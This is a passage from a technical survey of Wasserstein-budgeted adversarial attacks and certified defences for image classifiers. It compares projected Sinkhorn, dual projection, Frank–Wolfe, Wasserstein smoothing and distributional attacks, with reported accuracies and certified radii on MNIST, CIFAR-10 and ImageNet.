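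The projected Sinkhorn figures for ImageNet also include percentages, such as 38.1, that cannot come from 100 images. All ten figures that Wu and colleagues published for this attack match whole numbers of images out of 147 (38.1% is 56 of 147), so the attack probably ran on a different set of images from the other two. However, the choice of images is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points at a radius of 0.005.

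Scaling the budget by total mass explains much of why photographs seem to need far smaller radii than digits. In a digit with a mass of 100, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10 units of brightness by one pixel. In a CIFAR-10 image with an average channel value of 0.45, a radius of 0.005 allows about 7 units. In an ImageNet photograph of the same average brightness, 0.001 allows about 68. The budgets that break the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks are similar in units of brightness.

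### Running time

Dual projection needs fewer iterations than projected Sinkhorn on every data set. It takes 15 halvings, while projected Sinkhorn averages 80 to 116 iterations on MNIST, 33 or 79 on CIFAR-10 and about 43 or 72 on ImageNet, where the higher figure is for the smaller γ.

Each iteration of dual projection was also faster on the P100 graphics processor that Wu and colleagues used for their main timings. Together, the two factors make a complete dual projection on CIFAR-10 about 26 to 37 times faster than projected Sinkhorn with the smaller γ, and 11 to 15 times faster than with Wong's γ. On ImageNet, dual projection is roughly 10 times faster than projected Sinkhorn with the smaller γ.

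These ratios depend on the hardware. On an RTX 2080 Ti, dual projection loses its per-iteration advantage on ImageNet but would still finish in about a quarter of the time. The ratios exclude the time spent computing the classifier's gradient, which every attack needs at each step, so the speed-up for a complete attack is smaller.

Frank–Wolfe lowers accuracy quickly in its first few steps and has no step size to tune. Projected gradient descent with dual projection converges slightly faster overall, but only after a search over step sizes. On undefended networks, dual projection lowers accuracy more than Frank–Wolfe at nearly every radius tested, usually by less than 4 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the exact projection and to their use of default weights for Frank–Wolfe.

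### Defended networks as a test of the attacks

A moderately good attack breaks an undefended network once the radius is large enough, so networks trained to resist attacks show the differences between methods more clearly. Wu and colleagues tested two such networks on each of the smaller data sets. One came from Wong and colleagues, who had trained it on projected Sinkhorn attacks. Wu and colleagues trained the other on Frank–Wolfe attacks, which they chose for their speed. The released repository, *Code for Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, contains these models, so others can repeat the test.

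The table gives percentage accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10, with the standard networks for comparison. Projected Sinkhorn uses γ = 1/1,000 on MNIST and 1/10,000 on CIFAR-10. Dual projection and Frank–Wolfe include the repair.

| Network | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 86.5 | 0.6 | 39.6 |
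| MNIST, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 95.8 | 90.5 | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 81.0 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 82.6 | 80.1 | 56.8 | 62.6 |

Wong's MNIST network has 86.5% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 against the attack it was trained on, but dual projection reduces that to 0.6%. Frank–Wolfe leaves 39.6%, but this is a side effect of the repair, without which the attack leaves 0.0%. At a radius of 0.1, dual projection leaves the defended network with 1.1% accuracy and the standard network with 63.4%, so the training had made the network more vulnerable to a stronger attack.

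Training on Frank–Wolfe raises MNIST accuracy under dual projection to 59.7%. The resulting network is also more accurate against projected Sinkhorn (90.5%) than the network trained on that attack (86.5%), but it loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on unchanged digits.

On CIFAR-10, Wong's training provides some protection. Under the dual projection attack with a budget of 0.005, a network trained this way is 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.4% for the standard network. Training on Frank–Wolfe attacks instead raises this to 56.8% and slightly improves accuracy on unchanged images.

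The CIFAR-10 results also show that the 76% accuracy Wong and colleagues reported at a radius of 0.1 is too high. The Frank–Wolfe attack reduces their network's accuracy to 41.2% at a radius of only 0.005, so its true accuracy at 0.1 cannot be higher than that. The later comparison did not include their ℓ∞-certified network, so its reported 61% accuracy was measured only with projected Sinkhorn and may be just as inaccurate.

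The gain from training on Frank–Wolfe cannot all be credited to the better attack, because the training radii also differed. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues trained at a fixed radius of 0.005, the largest in their tests, with at most 30 Frank–Wolfe steps per image, while Wong and colleagues varied the radius between 0.01 and 0.38. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues used a fixed radius of 0.3 with 40 steps, while Wong and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 2.1. A fair test of the attacks as training tools would use the same radii for both, but this might be hard at large radii, since training on Frank–Wolfe collapsed when Wu and colleagues tried 0.4 and 0.5 on MNIST.

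### Overfitting to a weak attack

Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss in the ball around each training image, but in practice it lowers the loss at whatever image the attack returns. If the attack only reaches certain kinds of image, the network can learn to handle those while its loss stays high elsewhere in the ball. Testing with the same attack doesn't reveal this high loss, because the attack reaches only the same kinds of image again.

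Projected Sinkhorn limits training because its images stay too close to the originals and spread mass over many pixels. In the check on 100 MNIST digits, its brightest pixel had a value of 1.47, compared with 4.12 for unrepaired dual projection. Training on such diffuse changes includes few examples of brightness concentrated in a few pixels.

Hu and colleagues' improved attack helps show which restriction matters, because it keeps the entropic projection but takes a better gradient step. It needed an average radius of 0.135 to fool a standard MNIST network. The average smallest successful radius equals the area under the curve of accuracy against radius, so Wu and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. Interpolating linearly between the radii they tested gives an area of about 0.13 for dual projection and 0.14 for Frank–Wolfe, both with the repair. The three attacks are therefore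 about equally strong on an undefended network.

Hu's attack and dual projection give very different results on Wong's defended MNIST network. Hu's attack leaves 39% accuracy at a radius of 0.128, and therefore at least 39% at 0.1, where dual projection leaves 1.1%. Part of the gap could arise because Hu's attack may have taken few steps by the time it reached 0.1. The rest probably reflects the kind of change the network was trained on. The network resists diffuse changes, even when a better gradient step guides them, but not concentrated ones.

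Hu and colleagues also suspected that Wong's network had overfit to the original attack. At large radii, their defended network did worse than Wong's under that attack, even though it did better under the stronger one. They compared this with "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on a single-step attack resists that attack but fails against attacks with more steps. Giving their network more capacity did not close the gap.

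Training on a stronger attack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The networks trained on Frank–Wolfe do better against Frank–Wolfe than against dual projection, by 7.1 points on MNIST and 5.8 on CIFAR-10. Against the CIFAR-10 network trained on projected Sinkhorn, Frank–Wolfe was stronger than dual projection by 1 point, so the difference between the two attacks depends on how the network was trained.

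For the same reason, 59.7% and 56.8% are upper bounds. Wu and colleagues describe them as accuracies against all three attacks, but each is the lowest of three accuracies, one measured against each attack separately. Frank–Wolfe may succeed on an image where dual projection fails, so the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under all three attacks could be lower.

### Per-image attacks after 2020

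Wegel and colleagues attacked images in 2021 by changing the flow of mass between neighbouring pixels. After each gradient step, a standard solver returns the flow to the allowed set, where the total flow added is at most ε and no pixel value is negative. With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, their attack was about 160 times faster per image than Wong's method, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger.

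The flow attack is therefore faster but somewhat weaker. Wegel and colleagues describe their results as first experiments, without a thorough evaluation. They measure distance along rows and columns, so a diagonal move has length 2 instead of √2, and their radii are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, an undated paper that cites Wu and colleagues, reports the lowest accuracies on the defended networks. The attack uses unbalanced transport, which penalizes departures from the transport plan's required row and column sums instead of forbidding them, so an image's total brightness may change. It takes ten gradient steps, each followed by ten Sinkhorn-like iterations. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the attack.

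| Network | MNIST before | MNIST after | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.89 | 1.7 | 94.76 | 0.0 |
| Wong's defended network | 97.28 | 0.0 | 81.68 | 0.67 |
| Hu's defended network | 92.77 | 4.66 | 84.38 | 0.0 |

The same attack reduced accuracy from 90.13% to 0% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and from 61.6% to 3.35% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Subramanyam reports that the attack took 3.2 minutes to break the MNIST test set, while Hu's took 43 minutes on the same processor.

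The attack works under a different constraint, so these results do not show that it is stronger within a Wasserstein ball. Its stated limit of 0.2 applies to a transport plan rescaled to a mass of 1, and Subramanyam notes that the distance is not comparable with Wong's or Hu's. In the published algorithm, the step that computes the new image adds a positive amount to every pixel after the gradient step, so total brightness can change. Ten gradient steps of 0.02 could also change a pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. To compare the attack with dual projection, one would have to restore each image's original mass and measure its distance with a linear-programming solver.

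Other attacks use the Wasserstein distance without limiting how far mass moves within each image. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) changes the internal features of an image generator and minimises the Wasserstein distance between the original and the result. In tests on 90 images, this gave smaller Wasserstein distances than minimising the ℓ2 distance did. Bertolace and colleagues assign a transport plan to each image but count every move equally, however far the mass travels, and their budget applies to the average over the data set. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also applies its budget across a whole data set.

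Wu and colleagues' 2020 results appear to be the latest to compare several attacks on the same networks under a per-image budget based on pixel distance. Those networks are small or old by current standards: a convolutional network for digits, a residual network for 32-pixel images, and a ResNet-50 tested on 100 photographs. No comparable figures seem to exist for vision transformers or more recent defences.

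## Certified radii as lower bounds on the smallest attack

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound. Each one proves that the classifier assigns the same label to every image within some radius of the original, so no attack within that radius can succeed.

Let r be the smallest radius at which an adversarial example exists for a given image and classifier. An adversarial example at distance d proves that r is at most d, and a certified radius ρ proves that r is at least ρ. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, applies the same reasoning to ℓp budgets. If ρ is 0.01 and d is 0.3, r could be anywhere between them, a range that spans a factor of 30. A failed attack does not narrow this range. Both bounds must apply to the same classifier and use the same distance.

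### Why bounds on single pixels fail

Many certification methods compute the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, then carry these intervals through the network layer by layer. Wong and colleagues found that this does not work for Wasserstein budgets, because even a small budget allows all of a pixel's mass to move to its neighbours, or their mass to move into it.

In a digit with a total mass of 100, a white pixel holds 1% of the mass. A radius of 0.01 is enough to empty any one pixel, or to fill any one black pixel beside a white one, so the interval for each of these pixels runs from 0 to 1. The attacker can make only one such change, but the intervals do not include this shared limit. Together, they allow all the pixels in and around the strokes to change at once, which could turn the digit into another one.

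The intervals are still somewhat informative at smaller radii. Within a Wasserstein radius of ε, no pixel can change by more than ε times the total mass, so an ℓ∞ certificate implies a small Wasserstein certificate. Where Wong's MNIST network is provably robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, it is also robust within a Wasserstein radius of 0.001 on a digit of mass 100. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with an average channel value of 0.45, an ℓ∞ guarantee of 2/255 gives a radius of only about 0.000006.

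### Changes as flows between neighbours

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the first certified defence for Wasserstein budgets. It represents a change to an image as a flow δ, which lists the net mass crossing each border between adjacent pixels. Movement to the right or down is positive. Each pixel's new value is its old value, plus the flow in from the left and above, minus the flow out to the right and down.

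In a single row of pixels, the flow between two images is unique. The amount crossing each border is the original mass to its left minus the new mass to its left. In the six-pixel example, shifting the bright pattern by one pixel gives the flow (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0), which adds up to 1. Spreading the mass evenly gives (1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which adds up to 1.5. These totals are the Wasserstein distances found earlier.

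In two dimensions, different flows can produce the same image. Suppose an attacker moves 0.2 of the mass from the top left pixel of a 2×2 image to the bottom right one. The mass can go through the top right pixel, the bottom left one, or partly through each. It crosses two pixel borders in every case, so the total flow is 0.4. Adding a circular current around the four pixels can raise the total without changing the image.

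Levine and Feizi proved that the smallest total flow equals the Wasserstein distance, provided that the distance between two pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them, |i − i′| + |j − j′|. Any longer move can then be broken into steps of length 1 between neighbouring pixels. The proof builds on Ling and Okada's 2007 method for computing the Wasserstein distance faster.

The attacks of Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues instead use straight-line distance, under which the diagonal move in the example comes to 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. The grid distance is between 1 and √2 times the straight-line distance. A radius certified in grid distance must therefore be divided by √2 before it applies to straight-line attacks. An adversarial example at grid distance d needs no correction, because its straight-line distance is at most d. Levine and Feizi's published radii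 already include the division.

### From noisy flows to a certificate

The defence is a form of randomised smoothing. It classifies many randomly noised copies of the image with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. Levine and Feizi add the noise to the flows. They draw an independent amount for each border from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with standard deviation σ.

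An attacker who moves the image by a grid distance of ρ adds a flow of total size ρ. Since flows add up, noisy copies of the attacked image are noisy copies of the original with the noise centred on the attacker's flow instead of on zero. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ), so shifting its centre by v changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(√2|v|/σ). Over all borders, these factors multiply to at most exp(√2ρ/σ), so no label's probability can rise or fall by more than that factor.

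Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the correct label. All other labels together have probability 1 − p, so the correct label stays ahead as long as

p exp(−√2ρ/σ) ≥ (1 − p) exp(√2ρ/σ).

Solving for ρ gives the certified radius in grid distance, and dividing by √2 gives the radius in straight-line distance:

ρ₂ = (σ/4) log(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, for example, the certified radius is about 0.0115.

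Levine and Feizi estimate p because it can't be computed exactly. They use 1,000 noisy copies to identify the most likely label and another 10,000 to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on its probability. Even if all 10,000 copies get that label, the bound on p is only about 0.9997, which limits the radius to about 2.03σ. Using ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to 2.6σ.

### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

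A simpler certificate comes from adding independent Laplace noise to every pixel. A Wasserstein distance of ρ implies an ℓ1 distance of at most 2ρ, so halving the radius of an ℓ1 certificate gives a Wasserstein certificate. The table compares the two kinds of noise on MNIST. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

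| σ | Accuracy, flow noise (%) | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise (%) | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71 | 0.0101 | 98.87 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98 | 0.0132 | 97.44 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99 | 0.0095 | 91.11 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22 | 0 | 61.44 | 0 |

More noise scales up the radius for a given p but also makes the copies harder to classify, so an intermediate σ works best. At σ = 0.005, the median radius with flow noise equals the sampling limit of 2.03σ, so the number of copies, rather than the network, limits the certificate.

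The best median radius is 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise. For equal σ and p, the two radius formulas differ only by a factor of √2, so the rest of the gain comes from better classification of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.02, the underlying network correctly labels 79.7% of single noisy copies with flow noise and 67.1% with pixel noise.

Levine and Feizi explain this with the total brightness of a k × k patch, which could show whether a stroke passes through it. Pixel noise gives this total a variance of k²σ² because every pixel contributes. Flow noise inside the patch cancels, so only flow across the 4k pixel borders on its edge changes the total, and the variance is 4kσ². For a 10 × 10 patch, the variance falls from 100σ² to 40σ². Flow noise increases the variance for patches narrower than four pixels, and quadruples it for a single pixel in the image's interior. The gain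 therefore suggests that the network relies on larger shapes.

For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi add flow noise to each colour channel separately. They weight each channel's distance by that channel's share of the mass, which matches the single budget Wu and colleagues use.

| σ | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01 | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39 | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57 | 0.000223 |
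| 0.0005 | 68.75 | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.65 | 0.000127 |

The best median certified radius on CIFAR-10 is about 60 times smaller than on MNIST. Much of this difference comes from scaling the budget by total mass. A budget of 0.0132 allows an attacker to move 1.3 units of brightness by one pixel in an MNIST digit of mass 100, while a budget of 0.000223 allows about 0.3 units in a CIFAR-10 image with an average channel value of 0.45. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 certificate is about four times weaker.

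### Certified and attacked radii on the same model

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with projected Sinkhorn. The majority vote has no useful gradient, so they followed the gradient of the network's average label probabilities over 128 noisy copies of the image. After each step they checked the actual vote with 10,000 copies and counted an abstention as a successful attack. Repeated random votes could also produce an occasional false success, so they regard the measured accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under this attack.

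On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius. Part of this gap comes from Wong's radius schedule for the attack. On MNIST the schedule starts at 0.3, which is 23 times the certified median of 0.0132, so the test could not have found a gap smaller than that. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.001, about 4.5 times the certified median.

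The attack was also weak. On a standard MNIST network, the better gradient step of Hu and colleagues cut the average successful radius to less than a third. If the same improvement carried over to the smoothed classifier, a hundredfold gap would shrink to about thirtyfold. This is only a rough guide, because smoothing may change how much a better step helps. (Hu and colleagues also point out that the test clipped pixel values.)

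The gap on CIFAR-10 could be smaller. Dual projection fools a standard CIFAR-10 network on most images at a radius of 0.001, less than five times the smoothed classifier's certified median. Running an equally strong attack on the smoothed classifier would show how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the certificate.

Smoothing resisted projected Sinkhorn better than no defence on both data sets, but adversarial training did better at large radii on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The MNIST ranking is unreliable because dual projection later broke Wong's adversarially trained network. Later attacks cannot overturn the smoothed classifier's certificates, barring the small chance that sampling produced a wrong one, but the certificates cover much smaller radii.

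### Certifying a network without noise

Wegel and colleagues used the same flows in 2021 to certify an ordinary network directly. Their method works in four steps:

1. Choose a reference image R and describe each test image as a flow from R.
2. Write the conversion from flow to image as R + Aδ, where A is a fixed matrix that adds and subtracts the flows at each pixel.
3. Merge this conversion into the network's first layer. If that layer computes W₁x + b₁, its new weights are W₁A and its new constant term is W₁R + b₁.
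4. Apply an existing ℓ1 certification method to the new network, around the flow for the test image.

Every image within Wasserstein distance ε of the test image has at least one flow within ℓ1 distance ε of the test image's flow. If the certifier rules out a label change for every flow within that ℓ1 distance, it also rules out an adversarial example in the Wasserstein ball.

This formulation avoids bounding each pixel separately. In the merged first layer, the weight on a flow from pixel i to pixel j is the original weight of j minus that of i. A total flow of ε can therefore change a first-layer neuron by at most ε times the largest weight difference between adjacent pixels. A neuron that gives every pixel the same weight cannot change, because moving mass preserves the total brightness. Separate pixel intervals would allow all the pixels to brighten together and change this neuron a great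 deal.

The ℓ1 ball still includes flows that take more mass from a pixel than it holds. Wegel and colleagues exclude these flows by requiring R + Aδ ≥ 0, which needs a certifier that can handle sets with many flat faces. In their example with a linear classifier, the constraint raises the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. If the certifier is complete, so that it always finds a proof when one exists, the certified radius equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A standard solver can find this example directly for linear classifiers, but complete certification usually takes far too much computation for deep networks.

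Their main experiment used FROWN, an incomplete certifier, on 100 MNIST digits and a three-layer fully connected network. They tried six reference images: two of random noise, two with all the mass in one pixel, and two digits. The average certified radius hardly changed with the reference image, but the radii for individual digits differed considerably, so they kept the largest radius for each digit.

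These differences are surprising, because the reference image R should not matter. If δ₀ is the flow for the test image x, then R + A(δ₀ + η) = x + Aη for any additional flow η. The certifier therefore works with the same set of images and network outputs for every R. The differences may come from FROWN's numerical search or from the implementation. Keeping the largest radius is sound only if each certificate is valid.

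The certified radius was about four times that of a smoothed classifier whose underlying network had similar accuracy, around 98%. Wegel and colleagues measure grid distance, while Levine and Feizi publish straight-line radii. If the comparison used the published radii without conversion, the factor would be closer to 2.8 when both radii are measured in the same distance. The comparison is also between two different models, and Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general. FROWN scales poorly with network depth, whereas smoothing works with any network that can classify the noisy copies.

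The attack in this framework searches the same set of flows as the restricted certificate, so the two could give upper and lower bounds on a network's smallest adversarial radius, measured in the same distance. Each gradient step lowers the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring incorrect label. The total flow is an upper bound on the image's Wasserstein distance, because part of the flow may be circular. The attack is also much faster than Wong's but somewhat weaker, so its upper bound on the radius is looser. Wegel and colleagues call for larger tests of both the certificate and the attack.

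### Later certificates

Better ℓ1 certificates could improve Wasserstein smoothing, since its proof uses the ℓ1 result as a separate step. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a certificate that uses uniform noise between −λ and λ. Under this noise, the probability of a label changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance, so the certified radius is at least λ(2p − 1). The same argument applies to uniform noise on flows. At an equal standard deviation, uniform noise would give a larger radius than Levine and Feizi's Laplace formula when p is below about 0.992, and a smaller one above that. The gain would also depend on how well a network classifies images with each kind of noise.

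Their new method, splitting noise, gives substantially larger ℓ1 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it needs no random sampling for images stored in discrete brightness levels. It divides the range of each value at chosen points and replaces the value with the midpoint of its interval. Splitting noise would be harder to transfer to flows, because two flows for the same image can lead to different results, whereas with added noise they always lead to the same distribution of noisy images. The proof would therefore need a rule for choosing flows that keeps nearby images close together.

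Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, applied Wasserstein smoothing to heartbeat recordings. Each recording is one-dimensional, so its flow is unique and the certificate needs no correction for diagonal distance. With σ = 0.01, they report certificates for all the recordings at radii below 0.01. The certified share falls as the radius increases to about 0.1, then stays constant.

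That constant share is probably an estimation error. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate requires 1 − p to be smaller than about one in a trillion, but Wang and colleagues averaged only 100 noisy copies. If the average rounds to exactly 1, the formula accepts any radius. A lower bound on p with 95% confidence would limit the radius to about 0.012. In a separate test on attacked recordings, smoothing restored some correct labels at small distances but helped little beyond 0.06. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence has limited success and call for certificates designed for time series.

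*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy when the whole data distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance, including shifts in colour or brightness. The size of the change may vary from image to image, so the bound is on average accuracy and does not give a certified radius for a particular image.

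## Other attacks budgeted in Wasserstein distance

Some attacks, called distributional attacks, limit how far a whole data set may move, as Kumar's bound does. They treat each image as a single point whose mass is its share of the data set, whereas the per-image Wasserstein budget treats pixel brightness as mass. The distance an image moves is an ℓp norm of the change, often ℓ∞, so it doesn't depend on the positions of the pixels.

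### A budget shared between images

Give each of N labelled images a probability of 1/N. An attacker who replaces every image x_n with x′_n, and keeps its label, stays within a budget ε if

((1/N) Σ_n ‖x′_n − x_n‖^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

The attacker may also leave part of an image's probability at x_n and move the rest to x′_n, which in practice means altering the image only some of the time.

Suppose a classifier gets three images right, and their nearest misclassified points lie at distances of 2, 5 and 15, in units of 1/255. If each image has a fixed budget of ε = 4, the attacker can fool only the image at distance 2. A Wasserstein budget with p = 1 and the same ε limits only the average distance, so the three distances may add up to 12. Fooling the two easier images uses 7. The remaining 5 is a third of the distance needed for the hardest image, so the attacker can fool that image a third of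 the time. If p = 2, the squared distances may add up to 48. The two easier images use 4 + 25 = 29, and the remaining 19 lets the attacker fool the hardest image only 19/225, or about 8%, of the time.

| Budget | Image at 2 | Image at 5 | Image at 15 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for each image (p = ∞) | fooled | correct | correct | 66.7% |
| p = 2 | fooled | fooled | fooled 8% of the time | 30.5% |
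| p = 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled 33% of the time | 22.2% |

The attacker perturbs the easiest image by less than 4, the next by more than 4, and the hardest very little. As p grows, the largest perturbation dominates the average, and at p = ∞ the budget becomes the usual limit on each image. An average never exceeds the maximum, so every attack that satisfies the per-image limit also satisfies the shared one. True accuracy under a shared budget therefore cannot be higher than under a per-image budget of the same size.

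Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, expressed the worst-case error through these distances. If d_n is the distance from image n to the nearest misclassified point, the worst error for p = 1 is the smallest value over t ≥ 0 of

εt + (1/N) Σ_n max(0, 1 − t d_n).

The variable t acts as a penalty per unit of distance. In the example the optimal penalty is 1/15, at which the hardest image is just worth attacking, and the formula gives an error of 7/9, matching the accuracy of 22.2%. A minimum-norm attack is designed to find the distances d_n, so an attacker who knew them all could solve the distributional problem by sorting the images by distance and attacking those with the smallest distances until the budget ran out.

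### A first-order attack

Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, used gradients to divide the budget. For a small ε and an ℓ∞ cost, an image's loss can rise by about the size of its move times G_n, the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. Bai and colleagues proved that the average loss then rises by εΥ, to first order, where

Υ = ((1/N) Σ_n G_n^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

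The attack that achieves this moves each image along the sign of its gradient, by

ε (G_n/Υ)^(q−1).

For p = 2, q is also 2, and each image moves in proportion to its gradient. If three images have gradient sizes of 1, 5 and 7, then Υ is 5 and the moves are 0.2ε, ε and 1.4ε. The average loss rises by 5ε, compared with 4.33ε if every image moved by ε. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every image moves by ε, which is the fast gradient sign method. W-PGD, a distributional version of PGD, repeats smaller steps and uses a projection to keep the whole data set within budget.

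Cross-entropy is also a poor loss when images share a budget, because it keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack spends budget on images that are already misclassified. This wastes nothing when each image has a fixed budget, since one image cannot use another's. For the shared budget, Bai and colleagues adapted the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the correct label's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, negated so that a smaller lead means a higher loss. Their rectified version, ReDLR, equals DLR while the image is classified correctly and is constant at zero once it is not, so misclassified images have no gradient and the attack stops changing them.

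Bai and colleagues tested the losses on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The fixed-budget column comes from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

| Cost and budget | Fixed budget | Shared, cross-entropy | Shared, DLR | Shared, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
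| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

With DLR, and with cross-entropy under the ℓ∞ cost, measured accuracy was higher under the shared budget than under the fixed one. True accuracy cannot be higher under the shared budget, so those searches missed available attacks. With ReDLR, the shared budget lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 14 points.

The same first-order result gives a quick estimate of robustness without a full attack. If the average losses of correctly and wrongly classified images stay about the same, the overall average loss reveals the proportion of each. With L₀ as the average loss before the attack and L_wrong as the average over misclassified images, the share of the original accuracy that survives is about

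(L_wrong − L₀ − εΥ) / (L_wrong − L₀).

For a batch of 100 images on a ResNet-50, computing this estimate and a matching upper bound took 0.17 seconds, while AutoAttack took 271 seconds. Bai and colleagues call the estimate an asymptotic lower bound, meaning it holds only as ε shrinks to zero. At 8/255, under a fixed budget, the estimate exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is not a certificate.

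Another way to divide the budget is to optimise the division, as *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) does for neural networks that hedge financial risk. It writes each altered price path as the original plus a budget times a direction, then updates the budgets and directions by gradient steps while keeping the p-th power average of the budgets at the limit.

### Training against a shared budget

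Most adversarial training assumes a fixed budget per image. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the attack in TRADES, an established training method, with 20 steps of W-PGD using the ReDLR loss. The TRADES objective adds the loss on unchanged images to a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on an image and on its attacked copy. The researchers trained the network with cross-entropy because ReDLR has zero gradient on misclassified images, so the network would not learn from those images under it.

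Υ depends on the whole training set and changes whenever the network does, so the team estimated it from a random 10% of the images. They gave each batch a budget of εΥ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the same quantity computed on the batch, which gives batches with steeper gradients a larger budget. This shortcut weakens the attack. On the five starting networks, accuracy was up to 7.3 points higher than under the full W-PGD attack, though on one network the difference was only 0.03 points.

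All five networks came from RobustBench and already resisted fixed-budget attacks. Bai and colleagues trained each for at most 20 further passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with p = 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy before and after this training, using the best of eight training settings.

| Original training data | No attack | Fixed budget | Shared budget |
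|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

For every network, accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points under the shared budget and fell on unchanged images. Under a fixed budget, accuracy also rose for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10, but it fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Bai and colleagues attribute these losses to fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used. They suggest training from scratch on both kinds of attack, which would take much more computation.

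W-PGD was used for both training and testing, so these gains may reflect overfitting to that one attack, which is also a risk with Wong's defended networks. A later, stronger distributional attack is another reason for caution about the shared-budget figures.

### When the loss ranks classifiers wrongly

Le, Dao and colleagues present that attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (October 2026 version). They start from the mismatch between loss and misclassification, which ReDLR only partly corrects.

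Worst-case cross-entropy can rank a classifier that is always wrong above one that is always right, whatever the perturbation budget. For example, with ten labels, a classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.11 and each of the others slightly less than 0.1 is always right, but its cross-entropy is 2.21. Another that gives the true label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51 is always wrong, yet has a cross-entropy of only 0.71. If perturbing the image changes neither classifier's output, these are also their worst-case losses.

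Le and colleagues proved that a loss ranks all classifiers by their worst-case error, for every data set and budget, only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, DLR and the usual margin losses do not meet this condition. For these losses, there are data sets on which a classifier with almost 100% worst-case error has a lower worst-case loss than one with no errors. The proof covers every p, including the fixed-budget case, and assumes that the worst-case loss is computed exactly, so a better optimiser does not correct the ranking.

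The constructed cases are extreme and give little evidence of how often the rankings disagree in practice. However, Le and colleagues found a disagreement on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, where one pretrained network had both higher accuracy under attack and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 they compared it with, for p = 1, 2 and ∞.

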